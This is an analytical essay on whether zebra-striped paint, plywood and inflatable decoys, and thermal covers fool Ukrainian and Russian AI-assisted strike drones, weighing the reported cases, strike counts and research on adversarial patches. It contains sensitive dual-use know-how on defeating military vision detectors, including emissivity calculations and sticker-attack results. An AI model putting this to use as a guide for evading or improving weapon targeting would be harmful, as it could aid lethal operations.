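Analysts can't tell from a strike whether tyres on a bomber's wings disguised it unless they know how each drone chose its aim point. A burnt-out bomber is evidence against the tyres only if software picked it out. A pilot watching a video feed can easily recognise a bomber under tyres, and a drone flying to preset coordinates doesn't need to recognise anything. An intact bomber is just as hard to interpret, since the drone sent to attack it may have crashed or lost its signal on the way.

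### Zebra stripes and swirls

According to Khomenko, in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express reported on 30 May 2026 that a KamAZ, a heavy Russian truck, had been painted in black and white stripes. By 1 June Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, had collected pictures of two patterns: zebra stripes on a KamAZ and a swirling, leaf-like design on a Ural, another heavy truck. The paint covered most outer surfaces, including the wheels and tyres. In some places the crews may have brushed white over the factory green.

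The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might be the next step after the stripes, as each side adapts to the other. The dates make that unlikely. An article showing both designs appeared only two days after the first report of stripes, which is hardly enough time for Ukrainian developers to retrain a model and for Russian crews to notice and repaint. Two workshops with different preferences would explain the pictures equally well.

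*"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), a Russian article published by www1.ru on 31 May, said the KamAZ's stripes were a response to the Hornet's optics, but that nobody had yet reported how well they worked. Several pro-Russian bloggers gave similar explanations, and one of them also named the Hornet. *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a report by the broadcaster France 24 carried by Modern Ghana, quotes one of these bloggers, who doubted that the broken-up silhouette would affect modern algorithms, though "only actual combat experience will tell for sure". The doubt deserves some weight, because a pro-Russian blogger has little to gain from criticising the army's idea. None of these accounts quotes a Russian officer explaining the paint.

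The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle paint in 1917 to make a submarine officer at a periscope misjudge a ship's course, according to the Western Front Association's *Dazzle Camouflage makes a comeback* (2026). The officer had to estimate that course correctly for a torpedo of that period to hit. A drone corrects its own course until impact, so stripes on a truck have to prevent recognition instead.

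Dazzle paint also returned to ships over the summer. Covert Shores' *Russian Navy Reverts To Dazzle Camouflage To Hide From Drones* (2026) shows it on the missile corvette Mytishchi at Kronstadt in July. The Insider reported that on 10 August a captain photographed the cargo ship Mechta S in a Turkish port, covered in sharp blue, white and grey shapes. The Maritime Executive's *Ukrainian Strikes Hit Novorossiysk Naval Harbor* (2026) lists the paint, along with cables and netting, among the changes that merchant ships made under drone attack. Covert Shores says the Russian navy's various camouflages and deceptions have generally had poor results.

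### What paint could do for a truck

Paint is most likely to help when a drone is searching a road autonomously. Nobody has chosen a target yet, so a truck escapes if the detector doesn't mark it before the drone flies past. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the training data would "certainly have an effect" on the detector. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin thought the paint might work better than many people realise, because it makes the truck look unlike the images the detector was trained on.

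Both were reasoning from how detectors learn, and neither reported a test on a striped truck. Random patterns have had mixed results in experiments, so the effect could be small even if De Cubber is right that it exists.

De Cubber also made the point, perhaps a more important one, that a military model has to be narrow. A developer who trains it on army buses does not want it to mark school buses too. Ukrainian drones look for targets on roads that civilians also use, so a developer might want the model to rely on signs of military ownership. RFE/RL suggests that obvious signs would be dark green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles. Stripes can cover both. The detector might then still find a truck but no longer label it as military, and software set to report only military vehicles would ignore it. It isn't publicly known whether the Hornet's model distinguishes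 military vehicles from civilian ones.

Paint is also quick and cheap to apply. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that painting vehicles fits a war of attrition, in which each side gathers small advantages and forces the other to work on adapting. By that reasoning, the stripes can be worthwhile even if they don't fool most drones.

A person can see a zebra-striped truck from a long way off. Newdick thinks such paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be looking, even through a camera. This drawback matters more the more closely operators watch. An officer of the Azov corps, which flies Hornets, told Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that the AI can recognise and attack a target without an operator, but that the corps' policy is for the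 operator to make the decision. The officer also said that the automation lets a crew launch several drones at once.

An operator flying one drone can study the road and notice a striped truck that the software has missed. If the operator has to watch four video feeds, they probably rely on the boxes the software draws and may never look at the part of the picture where the truck is. Stripes could therefore protect a truck even when a human approves every strike, and the protection would grow as each operator took on more drones.

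Paint does little against a tracker that has already locked on, so Newdick assumes that the crews hope to avoid detection while the drone is searching and expect little from the paint in the final dive.

Thermal cameras are another problem for dazzle paint because they form a picture from heat. Marijan expects the paint to offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on a thermal camera. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare researcher at the London institute RUSI, said, however, that the result would depend on how the drone combines its thermal and ordinary cameras, and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat the truck gives off. The problem is greatest at night, when ordinary cameras pick up little of the paint anyway.

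The stripes could even make a truck easier to find. Newdick points out that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so with enough pictures of striped trucks, developers could train a drone to look for the pattern and treat anything carrying it as hostile. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may start marking things that resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian van or a design on a building. A human operator needs no retraining and can look for striped trucks as soon as the first photograph appears.

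### What Ukrainian officers and officials have said

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, gave the firmest denial that the stripes work. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he told Army TV on 3 June. UNITED24 Media's report on the interview, *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), has a headline that makes this sound like an observation, but it was a prediction made four days after the first report of a striped truck. Kolesnyk mentioned fuel tankers hit in recent days but didn't describe any of them as striped. A commander speaking on army television also has good reason to tell Russian drivers that their paint is useless. The prediction may well hold for pilots who choose targets by eye, but that wouldn't show that a machine-vision detector can recognise striped trucks.

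The Azov officer's interview, published on 9 June, is broader, but the officer never mentions paint. The officer said that no Russian tactic was yet protecting the supply trucks, and mentioned nets and men with shotguns posted every 50 metres along important roads. The officer also acknowledged that Russia might find an answer within a month or so. Altman's article introduces the subject of paint by linking the officer's words about Russia's search for countermeasures to Newdick's piece and including a picture of the painted trucks, with a caption saying the scheme is meant to confuse Ukraine's AI-assisted drones. The officer was anonymous and was describing the success of a campaign that the corps had helped to invent.

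A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed military technology programme, told RFE/RL that Russian forces keep testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but had "no comment on the specifics". One would expect that answer whether or not the stripes work. Confirming that they work would encourage Russia to paint more trucks, while revealing that they don't could lead crews to stop using a pattern that makes trucks conspicuous to human pilots.

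### Why strike counts and videos don't answer the question

Neither army nor any outside analyst appears to have published footage of a hit on a recognisably striped truck, or a count of losses by paint scheme. The available counts cover trucks of every colour. Clément Molin, a French analyst who maps the war, counted 600 Russian cargo trucks destroyed or damaged in official strike videos from June 2026 and 240 in those from the first week of July, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia bet 50 vehicles that the drones would miss*. The daily average rose from 20 to 34 after the stripes appeared.

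The stripes may still have worked. Ukraine was sending more drones, and nobody has published the number of painted trucks. If one truck in a hundred had stripes, even perfect protection would lower the total by only about 1 per cent. Russian forces were also fitting cages to some trucks, adding gun crews to important convoys and moving more traffic to back roads, so any effect of the paint would be mixed with the effects of these changes.

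A fall in the number of strikes can also mislead, because it may be due to lighter traffic rather than paint. In July a Kremlin-affiliated blogger wrote that Ukraine was hitting fewer vehicles on the M-14, a highway in the occupied south, only because drones had frightened most of the traffic away. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 20, 2026* (2026), which reports the claim, found evidence of at least four strikes on that road in the first twenty days of July, after weeks of heavy attacks in May and June.

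Strike videos are flawed in a more basic way, because Ukrainian units publish their hits. If a detector misses a striped truck, the drone flies on and the crew may never learn that the truck was there, so a successful disguise leaves no video. Even a hundred clips of burning striped trucks would not show how many others had got through. Most clips also don't show whether software or a person noticed the truck first.

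The Hornet's continued use is also weak evidence about whether the stripes worked. In October, a report in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Бензовоз снял бой огневой группы с украинским дроном "Марсианин"* (2026), described dashboard footage of a Hornet diving at the lead vehicle of a fuel convoy before a gun crew destroyed the drone. On 3 December the Russian military channel Zvezda showed another Hornet that a gun crew had shot down, and said Ukraine was using the type against traffic on the R-280 highway. Ukraine clearly still finds the drone worth sending, but it probably would even if stripes worked fairly well. RFE/RL gives a reported price of $6,000 per drone. If one Hornet in four hit a truck, each hit would cost $24,000 in drones. If paint halved that rate, each hit would cost $48,000, which could still be a good price for a tanker carrying several tons of fuel. The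 drones could also target unpainted trucks.

### A comparison that could settle it

A useful test would compare striped and plain trucks of the same model, on the same roads in the same weeks, with the same version of the drone's software. It would have to include the trucks that drones flew past as well as those they hit. Testers would also need to choose at random which trucks to paint. If commanders painted only the trucks on the most dangerous roads, striped trucks could suffer heavier losses even if the paint helped.

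The test should record separately whether the detector marked the truck and whether the drone hit it. In an invented example, drones make 100 passes over plain trucks and 100 over striped ones. The detector marks 80 of the plain trucks and only 50 of the striped ones, but operators spot most of the missed trucks by eye, and the drones hit 40 plain trucks and 37 striped ones. The paint greatly reduces detection by the software but saves only three trucks.

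Russia could run part of this test without knowing anything about the software, by logging every trip and every loss. If drones destroyed plain trucks on 2 per cent of trips and striped trucks on 1 per cent, Russia would need about 2,300 trips of each kind, by a standard calculation, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That assumes the trips are independent, which is not true of trucks travelling in the same convoy.

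Ukraine could measure the effect on the detector much more easily. If the true detection rates for plain and striped trucks were 80 and 50 per cent, about 40 separate passes of each kind of truck would give the same chance of detecting the difference. Developers could run recorded video of striped trucks through the model in use when it was recorded, provided they kept the recordings in which the model had marked nothing. They could also paint their own truck and fly a drone past it. American forces, who have demonstrated the Hornet on ranges in Germany and California, could do the same, but Russian crews could also use any published result to decide whether to keep painting.

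## Can decoys fool a model that has learned to recognise real vehicles?

Decoys can probably fool a model that has learned to recognise real vehicles, at least until developers train it on the decoys. The published cases are weaker evidence of this than they look, because a person usually seems to have chosen the decoy as a target.

A decoy is meant to cause a false alarm, whereas stripes are meant to cause a missed detection. It works when the model scores a worthless object above the confidence threshold, and the drone may then use its only warhead on a plywood decoy.

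Training on real vehicles gives a detector limited protection against decoys. The detector learns to distinguish howitzers from bushes, sheds and empty road by the edges and shapes that decoy makers copy. Unless the training images include decoys labelled as decoys, training does not teach the model to use the features that distinguish a copy from the original.

Labelling errors can make a model more vulnerable to decoys. The BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* reports that imitations make up at least half of some types of weapon deployed in Ukraine. If the people labelling drone footage mistake some of these for real weapons, the model learns to make the same mistake.

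Decoys also make the threshold harder to choose, because developers have reason to raise it to exclude decoys and to lower it to detect striped vehicles. Suppose a striped truck scores 0.4 and a dummy truck scores 0.7. With any threshold low enough to report the striped truck, the model also reports the dummy, so no setting works well against an army that uses both disguises.

### What the makers copy

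The outline is the cheapest feature to copy. A Ukrainian volunteer group, Reaktyvna Poshta, makes flat-pack plywood models of the M777 howitzer for about $500 to $600 each, according to the BBC. Two people can assemble another group's version in three minutes without tools. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) describes decoys ranging from $30 imitations of the Stugna, an anti-tank missile launcher, to close copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. The Russian firm Rusbal makes two-dimensional decoys to mislead observers in the air or in space. A flat picture should work best from directly overhead and look increasingly distorted to a drone that descends at an angle.

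A real vehicle's surface is hard to copy, since plywood is flat and an inflatable has seams and bulges. A wreck avoids the problem because it is a real vehicle. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a damaged Russian tank that troops had camouflaged to look like a working tank that had just fired. The working tank was much better hidden, in a separate shelter nearby.

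Many decoy makers now add heat. Forces News describes inflatables with a built-in heat source, and Sandboxx reports that a Russian regiment puts heat packs in its own. The Chinese company Gauss advertises models that imitate both the heat and the radio signals of real equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). Volunteers in Novosibirsk wrap heating wire round the torsos of dummy soldiers, under the jacket. A warm patch still does not reproduce the full heat pattern of a vehicle's engine, exhaust and wheels.

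Movement is the hardest cue to copy. Crews can move an inflatable to a new position, which makes it more believable from one day to the next, but it can't drive. Most reported decoys imitate guns, launchers, air-defence systems and parked aircraft, which spend much of their time standing still. A stationary dummy offers less protection to trucks on the road, the Hornet's main target, and is a poor lure for a basic Molniya, whose software steers towards moving objects.

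A decoy's surroundings also matter, though perhaps more to people than to software. A convincing gun position has wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets. An officer of Ukraine's 33rd Mechanised Brigade told the BBC that one such position fooled a visiting commander, who asked who had ordered the artillery in. A detector might respond to the ruts if most of its training pictures of guns contained them. The toilets are meant to fool human analysts, as are the heated shelters in Gauss's catalogue, which suggest that a vehicle is parked inside. A detector marks what is visible in the picture, so only someone reasoning about the shelter would conclude that it was worth a strike.

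### Who chose the decoys that drones hit?

The best-known cases involve Russian Lancet drones. Video from late 2023 shows one hitting what looks like a Ukrainian Su-25 attack aircraft. The Aviationist's *Watch This* (2023) examined the frames and found that the wings joined the fuselage in the wrong place, the cockpit looked fake and the landing gear was too thin. The War Zone's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy* notes that an operator normally controls a Lancet. At long range, the drone would probably need either a relay for the operator's link or fixed coordinates. Either way, a person would have picked the aircraft, not a detector on the drone.

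Pavlo Narozhny of Reaktyvna Poshta, a decoy maker, told the BBC that one plywood M777, nicknamed Tolya, had survived hits from at least 14 Lancets in more than a year at the front, with soldiers repairing it with tape and screws. At the reported price of $35,000 each, 14 Lancets would cost $490,000. Narozhny has an obvious interest in the story, and the BBC presents it as a claim. Even if it is accurate, it may not show that a model was fooled, because Lancet operators probably chose the target each time, whatever help the drone gave them in the final approach.

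On 26 January 2026 a Russian BM-35 drone hit what Moscow called an F-16 at Kanatove airfield. United24 Media's *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16* cites open-source analysts who identified the target as a full-scale mock-up. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that more Russian drones were carrying Starlink satellite terminals at the time. A Starlink link would let an operator watch the approach, so this was probably another human mistake, though the video alone can't prove it.

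People certainly made the decision to fire in the missile cases. Russian troops lost sight of an M270 rocket launcher, then called in a $3 million Iskander missile when one of their drones appeared to find it again among trees. According to a Czech blogger cited by Kyiv Post, the missile hit an inflatable decoy. Army Recognition, citing a Washington Post report, says wooden HIMARS decoys drew at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks.

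These cases show that people looking through a drone's camera mistake decoys for real weapons, even when they have more time than the 9 to 18 seconds of a Hornet's final approach. This weakens human review, one of the main safeguards against machine error. When stripes confuse the detector, an operator who can see the raw video may still save the strike, because a striped truck is obvious to a person. But decoys are made to fool people, so the operator may approve the detector's mistake.

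Accounts of Russian decoys give more detail about the decoys than about strikes on them. In September 2023 bloggers spotted inflatable T-72 tanks near the Zaporizhzhia front in drone video, according to Protothema's *Drone video shows inflatable Russian tanks on the battlefield*. The dummy Kozerog launcher that Defense Express describes became public because Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had recognised it as a fake. These accounts don't show that Ukrainian decoys are better, because each army likes to publish the other's mistakes. A Ukrainian crew that wastes a drone on a dummy may never find out, and has little reason to post the video if it does.

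The Kozerog trick depends on how people search. After a Russian weapon fires, Ukrainian drone operators look for the source, find the exposed dummy, and may overlook the real launcher hidden nearby. A detector, by contrast, would report both objects if both scored above the threshold. But a one-way drone can attack only one of them, and a program that chose the highest score would pick an exposed dummy over a launcher under netting. How the drones' programs rank several targets is not public.

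One Russian deception does seem to be aimed at software. In November 2026 Russian forces began using mannequins to set up false positions for mobile fire teams, the gun crews that shoot at drones, along roads in occupied territory. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes the positions, and the Ukrainian news agency UNN says the mannequins are meant to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. Neither source reports a drone attacking one of the positions. The mannequins might also be useful without drawing an attack, by making a road look better defended than it is.

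If a drone with no link to an operator hit a decoy, that would be much stronger evidence that the decoy had fooled the model. The V2Us from late 2025, in which Ukrainian technicians found no modem, are the obvious candidates. Investigators would still have to rule out a strike on preset coordinates.

### Can the software tell a decoy from the real thing?

CSIS's study says that AI-powered software "counters decoys and camouflage" and picks up distinctions that human observers might miss. But it also lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among current problems, saying that they confound both algorithms and human operators. These statements could both be true if software copes with decoys it has trained on and fails on new ones, and CSIS says that Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their models for this reason. The study draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers, and it supports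 neither statement with figures on how many decoys the software rejected or mistook for real vehicles.

Ukraine's defence ministry says the software can reduce mistakes by using geometry, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The ministry gives no error rate, list of the decoys involved or description of a test. All three cues are plausible, but it is unclear how often a small drone can use them.

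How well a model can tell a decoy from a real vehicle by its shape depends on image resolution. In Shrestha and colleagues' decal study, each pixel of the simulated camera covers 0.42 metres at a range of 300 metres. At that range, a vehicle 7 metres long would span about 17 pixels, enough for a rough outline. A detail 10 centimetres wide, such as a suspiciously thin undercarriage leg, would not fill a pixel until the drone was about 70 metres away, roughly two and a half seconds before impact at 100 kilometres an hour. With any lens, the outline would be visible well before the flaws.

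Telling a decoy from a real vehicle by its surface texture requires even finer image detail, and mud or netting can hide the texture of both. Training a model to reject vehicles with unusual surfaces may also make it reject real trucks painted with zebra stripes.

Heat is the most promising of the three cues, but the drone needs a thermal camera to use it. CSIS describes the ZIR add-on for strike drones as a computer and a digital camera, and mentions no thermal sensor. The study's clearest example of heat as a cue is the Skydio X10D, an American reconnaissance drone whose thermal camera lets a human operator judge whether a vehicle was recently active or has been abandoned. An attack drone that treated every cold vehicle as fake would ignore real trucks parked overnight, and it would still mistake a dummy with a good heater for a real vehicle.

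CSIS lists the ZIR software's target types as infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air-defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks, but not decoys. The list may be incomplete. If it is complete, the software can reject a dummy only by giving it a low score for every target type.

*The Times*, a Euromaidan Press article relaying the British newspaper's report, says that Russian drones and satellites can now distinguish traditional inflatable decoys from real equipment. This is better evidence that decoys leave visible clues than that a strike drone can use them. Analysts can compare several images taken over hours or days, while the drone has only its own view during one approach.

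To test the ministry's claim, developers would need footage of real vehicles and decoys of the same types, taken from the same heights and angles, including some decoys that the model had never trained on. They would have to report both the share of decoys that the model mistook for real vehicles and the share of real vehicles that it missed, because a model that reported nothing would have a perfect score on decoys.

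### What a false alarm costs

Those two numbers determine how many strikes the decoys absorb. Suppose a drone unit attacks everything its detector reports. The share of strikes that it wastes is:

$$w = \frac{aD}{dV + aD}$$

Here $V$ is the number of real vehicles, $d$ is the share of them that the detector reports, $D$ is the number of decoys and $a$ is the share of decoys that it accepts. With 100 vehicles, 50 decoys and a detection rate of 90 per cent, the detector reports 90 vehicles. If it accepts 30 per cent of the decoys, it adds 15 false targets, and the decoys draw 15 of 105 strikes, or 14 per cent. If it accepts 80 per cent, the decoys draw 40 of 130 strikes, or 31 per cent.

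Developers may have to raise the threshold to cut the share of decoys accepted as real from 80 to 30 per cent. If this also cut the detection rate for real vehicles from 90 to 70 per cent, the wasted share would be about 18 per cent, and 20 more real vehicles would go unreported. The decoys would then still protect real vehicles, even though the model rejected most of the decoys.

Whether they pay for themselves depends on the drone. Using $550 for a decoy, the middle of Reaktyvna Poshta's price range, and assuming one drone per accepted decoy, the sums are:

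| Drone | Reported price | Drones lost at 30% accepted | Drones lost at 80% accepted | Cost of the 50 decoys |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lancet | $35,000 | $525,000 | $1,400,000 | $27,500 |
| Hornet | $6,000 | $90,000 | $240,000 | $27,500 |
| Molniya, first version | $300 | $4,500 | $12,000 | $27,500 |

The decoys cover their cost against the Hornet once its detector classifies about 9 per cent of them as real vehicles, while 2 per cent is enough against the Lancet. They lose money against the cheapest Molniya even if every one draws a drone, unless crews can repair and reuse them. The basic Molniya has no detector, so its rows represent an operator's mistakes. Cheaper dummies change the result, and Militarnyi reports that some inflatable aircraft on Chinese and Russian online marketplaces cost only a few hundred dollars.

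When a drone hits a decoy, the attacker loses the chance to destroy a vehicle as well as the price of the drone. If the unit has only 60 drones, spreads them evenly over the detector's reports and destroys whatever it hits, it destroys 60 vehicles when there are no decoys, about 51 at the lower acceptance rate and about 42 at the higher one. With 130 drones or more, it can hit every reported object at either rate, and the decoys no longer save any vehicles. Decoys are therefore most useful against an attacker who is short of drones, and it is less safe to assume such a shortage now than when Ukraine was buying AI-enhanced drones by the thousand.

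Radar decoys can quickly lose their cost advantage. Russia mixes unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones into its long-range attacks. The decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a reflector that returns a strong radar echo, so they resemble armed drones on radar even if they look crude to the eye. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, puts their price below $10,000, compared with several hundred thousand to several million dollars for a Western interceptor missile. Ukraine responded with cheaper interceptors such as the $2,500 Sting drone, which can cost less than the decoy it destroys.

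### Maurin's case for deceiving the whole chain

Édouard Maurin wants armies to treat deception as an attack on the entire automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, including its speed. In this view, a false target can be useful without drawing a strike. It gives the enemy a false picture if the software accepts it, and it uses up computing capacity or someone's attention even if the software or an analyst eventually rejects it. Maurin would judge deception by whether the enemy spends more than the deceiver and whether troops gain more freedom to act.

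Maurin's supporting example involves people rather than automated classifiers. In January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, Maurin made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench that Ukrainian troops were due to occupy. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers coming out to check, apparently with a prisoner, which revealed who held the trench. Maurin says the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result", and adds that not every targeting chain is automated.

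Maurin also has a commercial interest, which the article discloses. He founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys and uses software to imitate tactical signatures, so an army persuaded by his argument could become a customer. The article is more credible than a sales pitch because it acknowledges the missing evidence, but its argument remains unproven without that evidence.

Maurin acknowledges that the proposal has a limit. A new false signature may work at first, but a system trained on confirmed examples can learn to label it as fake. Decoy makers therefore have a reason to keep changing their designs, but they can't easily tell which ones still work. Though the Pokrovsk call got a visible answer within two minutes, a crew whose decoy gun stands untouched for a week doesn't know whether the software rejected it, an operator recognised it as a dummy, or no drone came that way.

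## How far can a vehicle hide its heat from a thermal camera?

A parked truck with a cold engine can probably nearly match the ground in a thermal image, given a good net and the right weather. A moving truck can't hide nearly as well, because its engine, exhaust and tyres keep producing heat that has to escape. Neither army appears to have published measurements of its covers, so the evidence is mostly manufacturers' statements, videos of failures and experiments on civilian cars.

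### What the camera measures

An ordinary camera records reflected light, while a thermal camera records infrared radiation of a much longer wavelength, most of which ordinary surfaces give off because they are warm.

The heat a surface radiates depends on its temperature and its emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that compares it with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. *Emissivity Correction Changes the Maintenance Decision* (Ullah, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), a study of thermal images of electrical substations, lists emissivities of 0.85 to 0.95 for intact paint on metal and about 0.1 for clean aluminium. An opaque surface that emits poorly reflects well, so a camera pointed at clean aluminium mostly records heat reflected from whatever the metal faces.

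The usual equation, set out in *Effects of Ambient Temperature and Relative Humidity on Subsurface Defect Detection*, adds up the object's own radiation, the radiation it reflects and a contribution from the air in between. At short range the air matters little, and leaving it out gives the temperature that the surface appears to have:

$$T_{\text{app}}^4 = \varepsilon\,T_{\text{obj}}^4 + (1-\varepsilon)\,T_{\text{refl}}^4$$

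Here $\varepsilon$ is the emissivity, $T_{\text{obj}}$ is the surface's real temperature and $T_{\text{refl}}$ is the apparent temperature of whatever it reflects, all temperatures in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). A flat roof mostly reflects the sky, which can look very cold. Its apparent temperature ranged from about −22 to +21 °C in Ullah and colleagues' pictures.

The table applies the equation to a hypothetical evening. The truck's roof is at 30 °C, the ground is at 15 °C with an emissivity of 0.95, and the clear sky has an apparent temperature of −20 °C.

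| Roof surface | Emissivity | Apparent temperature | Difference from the ground |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary paint | 0.90 | 26 °C | 12 degrees too warm |
| Clean aluminium film | 0.10 | −14 °C | 27 degrees too cold |
| Cover chosen to match | 0.61 | 13 °C | None |
| The same cover after cloud raises the sky to 5 °C | 0.61 | 21 °C | 6 degrees too warm |

The film hides the truck's warmth but makes it look like a cold rectangle, which is even more conspicuous. The matching cover works until the weather changes. The film's effect also depends on which way the surface faces. A film-covered panel that reflected only the ground would appear to be at about 15 °C and would almost disappear, but a drone diving from above sees more of the roof, which reflects the sky, than of the sides. Dirt can also make a low-emissivity surface less effective. Ullah and colleagues cite emissivities of 0.85 to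 0.98 for heavily weathered outdoor metal, about the same as for paint.

### Cloaks, nets and trees

The best-documented failures involve soldiers' thermal cloaks. Trench Art, a military news site, describes a night when drones of Ukraine's 63rd Mechanised Brigade found Russian soldiers under cheap thermal blankets because the blankets showed up as cold spots among the foliage. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British Army colonel quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s anti-drone cloaks are useless* (2025), said the contrast makes wearers easier to find.

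A cloak can also be too warm. Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops can’t hide from Ukraine’s killer night drones* (2025) cites a Russian field manual that tells soldiers to hang the cape outside in the shade before wearing it, so that it isn't warmer than the night landscape. UNN's *More than armor* notes that ordinary thermal blankets also trap the wearer's heat. Better materials seem to help. Trench Art cites a company's test in which a $400 blanket more or less blended in and a $4 one didn't. The videos of failed cloaks don't show how often cloaks work.

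Armies cover vehicles with multispectral nets, which are meant to work against several kinds of sensor at once. The Swedish company Saab sells static nets for parked vehicles and fitted covers for moving ones under the name Barracuda. Janes reports that the nets have a pattern of blocks that differ in both thermal and visible signature, and that the fitted covers absorb some of the heat from the vehicle beneath. This patchwork should look more like natural ground than a uniform sheet does.

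Saab's *A perfect match for full protection* acknowledges that its fitted covers leave a tank's tracks bare, so the tracks may show up after a long day's driving, and that a gun that has just fired is hard to mask. Saab recommends parking under a static net between engagements. It sells both products, but the weaknesses it admits are believable because they concern its own covers.

The company's *Camouflage for the win* gives less convincing evidence that the products work. Daniel Smith, a Swedish officer who interviewed more than 50 Ukrainian fighters, recalls some saying that thermal optics could not detect them at night under Barracuda equipment. They gave no distances or camera types, and soldiers rarely learn which drones had them in view but failed to detect them.

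More fundamentally, insulation delays heat but doesn't remove it. Suppose an idling engine releases 5 kilowatts of heat under a closed 50-square-metre cover. Once everything has warmed through, each square metre has to shed 100 watts. In a light wind, that would keep an ordinary cover very roughly 10 degrees above the air temperature, however thick the insulation. Vents let the heat out, but the hot air can warm whatever it touches. A shield around an exhaust pipe blocks the view of the hottest metal, but it slowly heats up too.

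The ground temperature a crew has to match changes with the time of day. After sunset, the thin metal of an unused truck can cool faster than the ground and look too cold even without a cover. Around dawn and dusk, the two may briefly be about equally warm. A truck that has just been driven doesn't benefit from this, because its tyres and engine stay warm for some time after it stops.

Trees are the cheapest cover. A thick canopy blocks thermal radiation as well as visible light, though gaps between the leaves let some of both through. Cut branches work less well than living ones and, according to Saab, defeat some sensors for only a few hours.

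On 20 August 2026 Lenta.ru reported that Russian AI drones could now find vehicles under tree crowns. The claim came from the Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika, which was commenting on footage of a strike on a Ukrainian Humvee carrying a rocket launcher. The channel said the software no longer needs a full silhouette and can use fragments of the vehicle, movement and changes between frames, none of which is a heat cue.

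A detector could plausibly learn to recognise partly hidden vehicles, and the Ukrainian Avengers team already tests its models on tanks in bushes. But one strike video is far from enough to show that smart optics make forest camouflage ineffective, as the channel concluded.

### Warm, visible and still unrecognised

A cover that fails to hide a vehicle from a thermal camera may still keep the detection model from recognizing it. The image may show a bright shape that any person would investigate, while the model gives it a low score because the outline is unlike those it was trained on.

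Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, tested stickers for disguising heat on two real Mercedes cars. They built a computer model of the car from infrared photographs, then used a program to calculate the shapes of five stickers for its doors, roof, bonnet and rear. They cut the stickers from aluminium film 0.08 millimetres thick. The film had an emissivity of about 0.1, against 0.8 for the car, so the stickers looked cold to a thermal camera without changing the car's temperature.

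With the engine running, the detector missed the car with calculated sticker shapes in 91 per cent of images, compared with 6 per cent for randomly shaped stickers and under 1 per cent for the bare car. The random stickers used the same film, so the calculated shapes clearly mattered. An hour after the engine stopped, the detector still missed the car with the calculated shapes in 88 per cent of images. In simulation, these stickers also hid the car from six other detectors in 73 to 96 per cent of cases. Most of the visible-light patterns worked much less well against other detectors.

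This is a much larger physical effect than Shrestha and colleagues found with their printed decal, but the conditions were very different from those of a drone attack. The camera stood on a tripod 1 to 2 metres high, and the program had prepared the stickers for distances of 1 to 8 metres. The detector had been trained on American street scenes. The experiment shows that film can fool a thermal detector at close range, but not whether it would work from above at a distance of 300 metres.

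Patterns designed to hide people have worked from somewhat farther away. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports a success rate above 88 per cent beyond 25 metres for a shaped, heat-blocking patch. Earlier designs listed in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) used small light bulbs or insulating material laid out like a QR code.

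Fine detail is of little use in infrared because heat spreads and thermal cameras have few pixels. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits its designs to smooth, curved cold patches. A single design for all wearers succeeded in 93 per cent of physical tests. Large, simple shapes should also work better at a distance, as with stripes, but nobody in these studies tested them on a truck.

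### One pattern for two cameras

A truck is harder to hide from a drone that carries both visible-light and infrared cameras, because a printed pattern may do nothing in infrared and a shiny film may not change how the truck looks in visible light. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a single patch whose shape lowers detection scores in both kinds of image.

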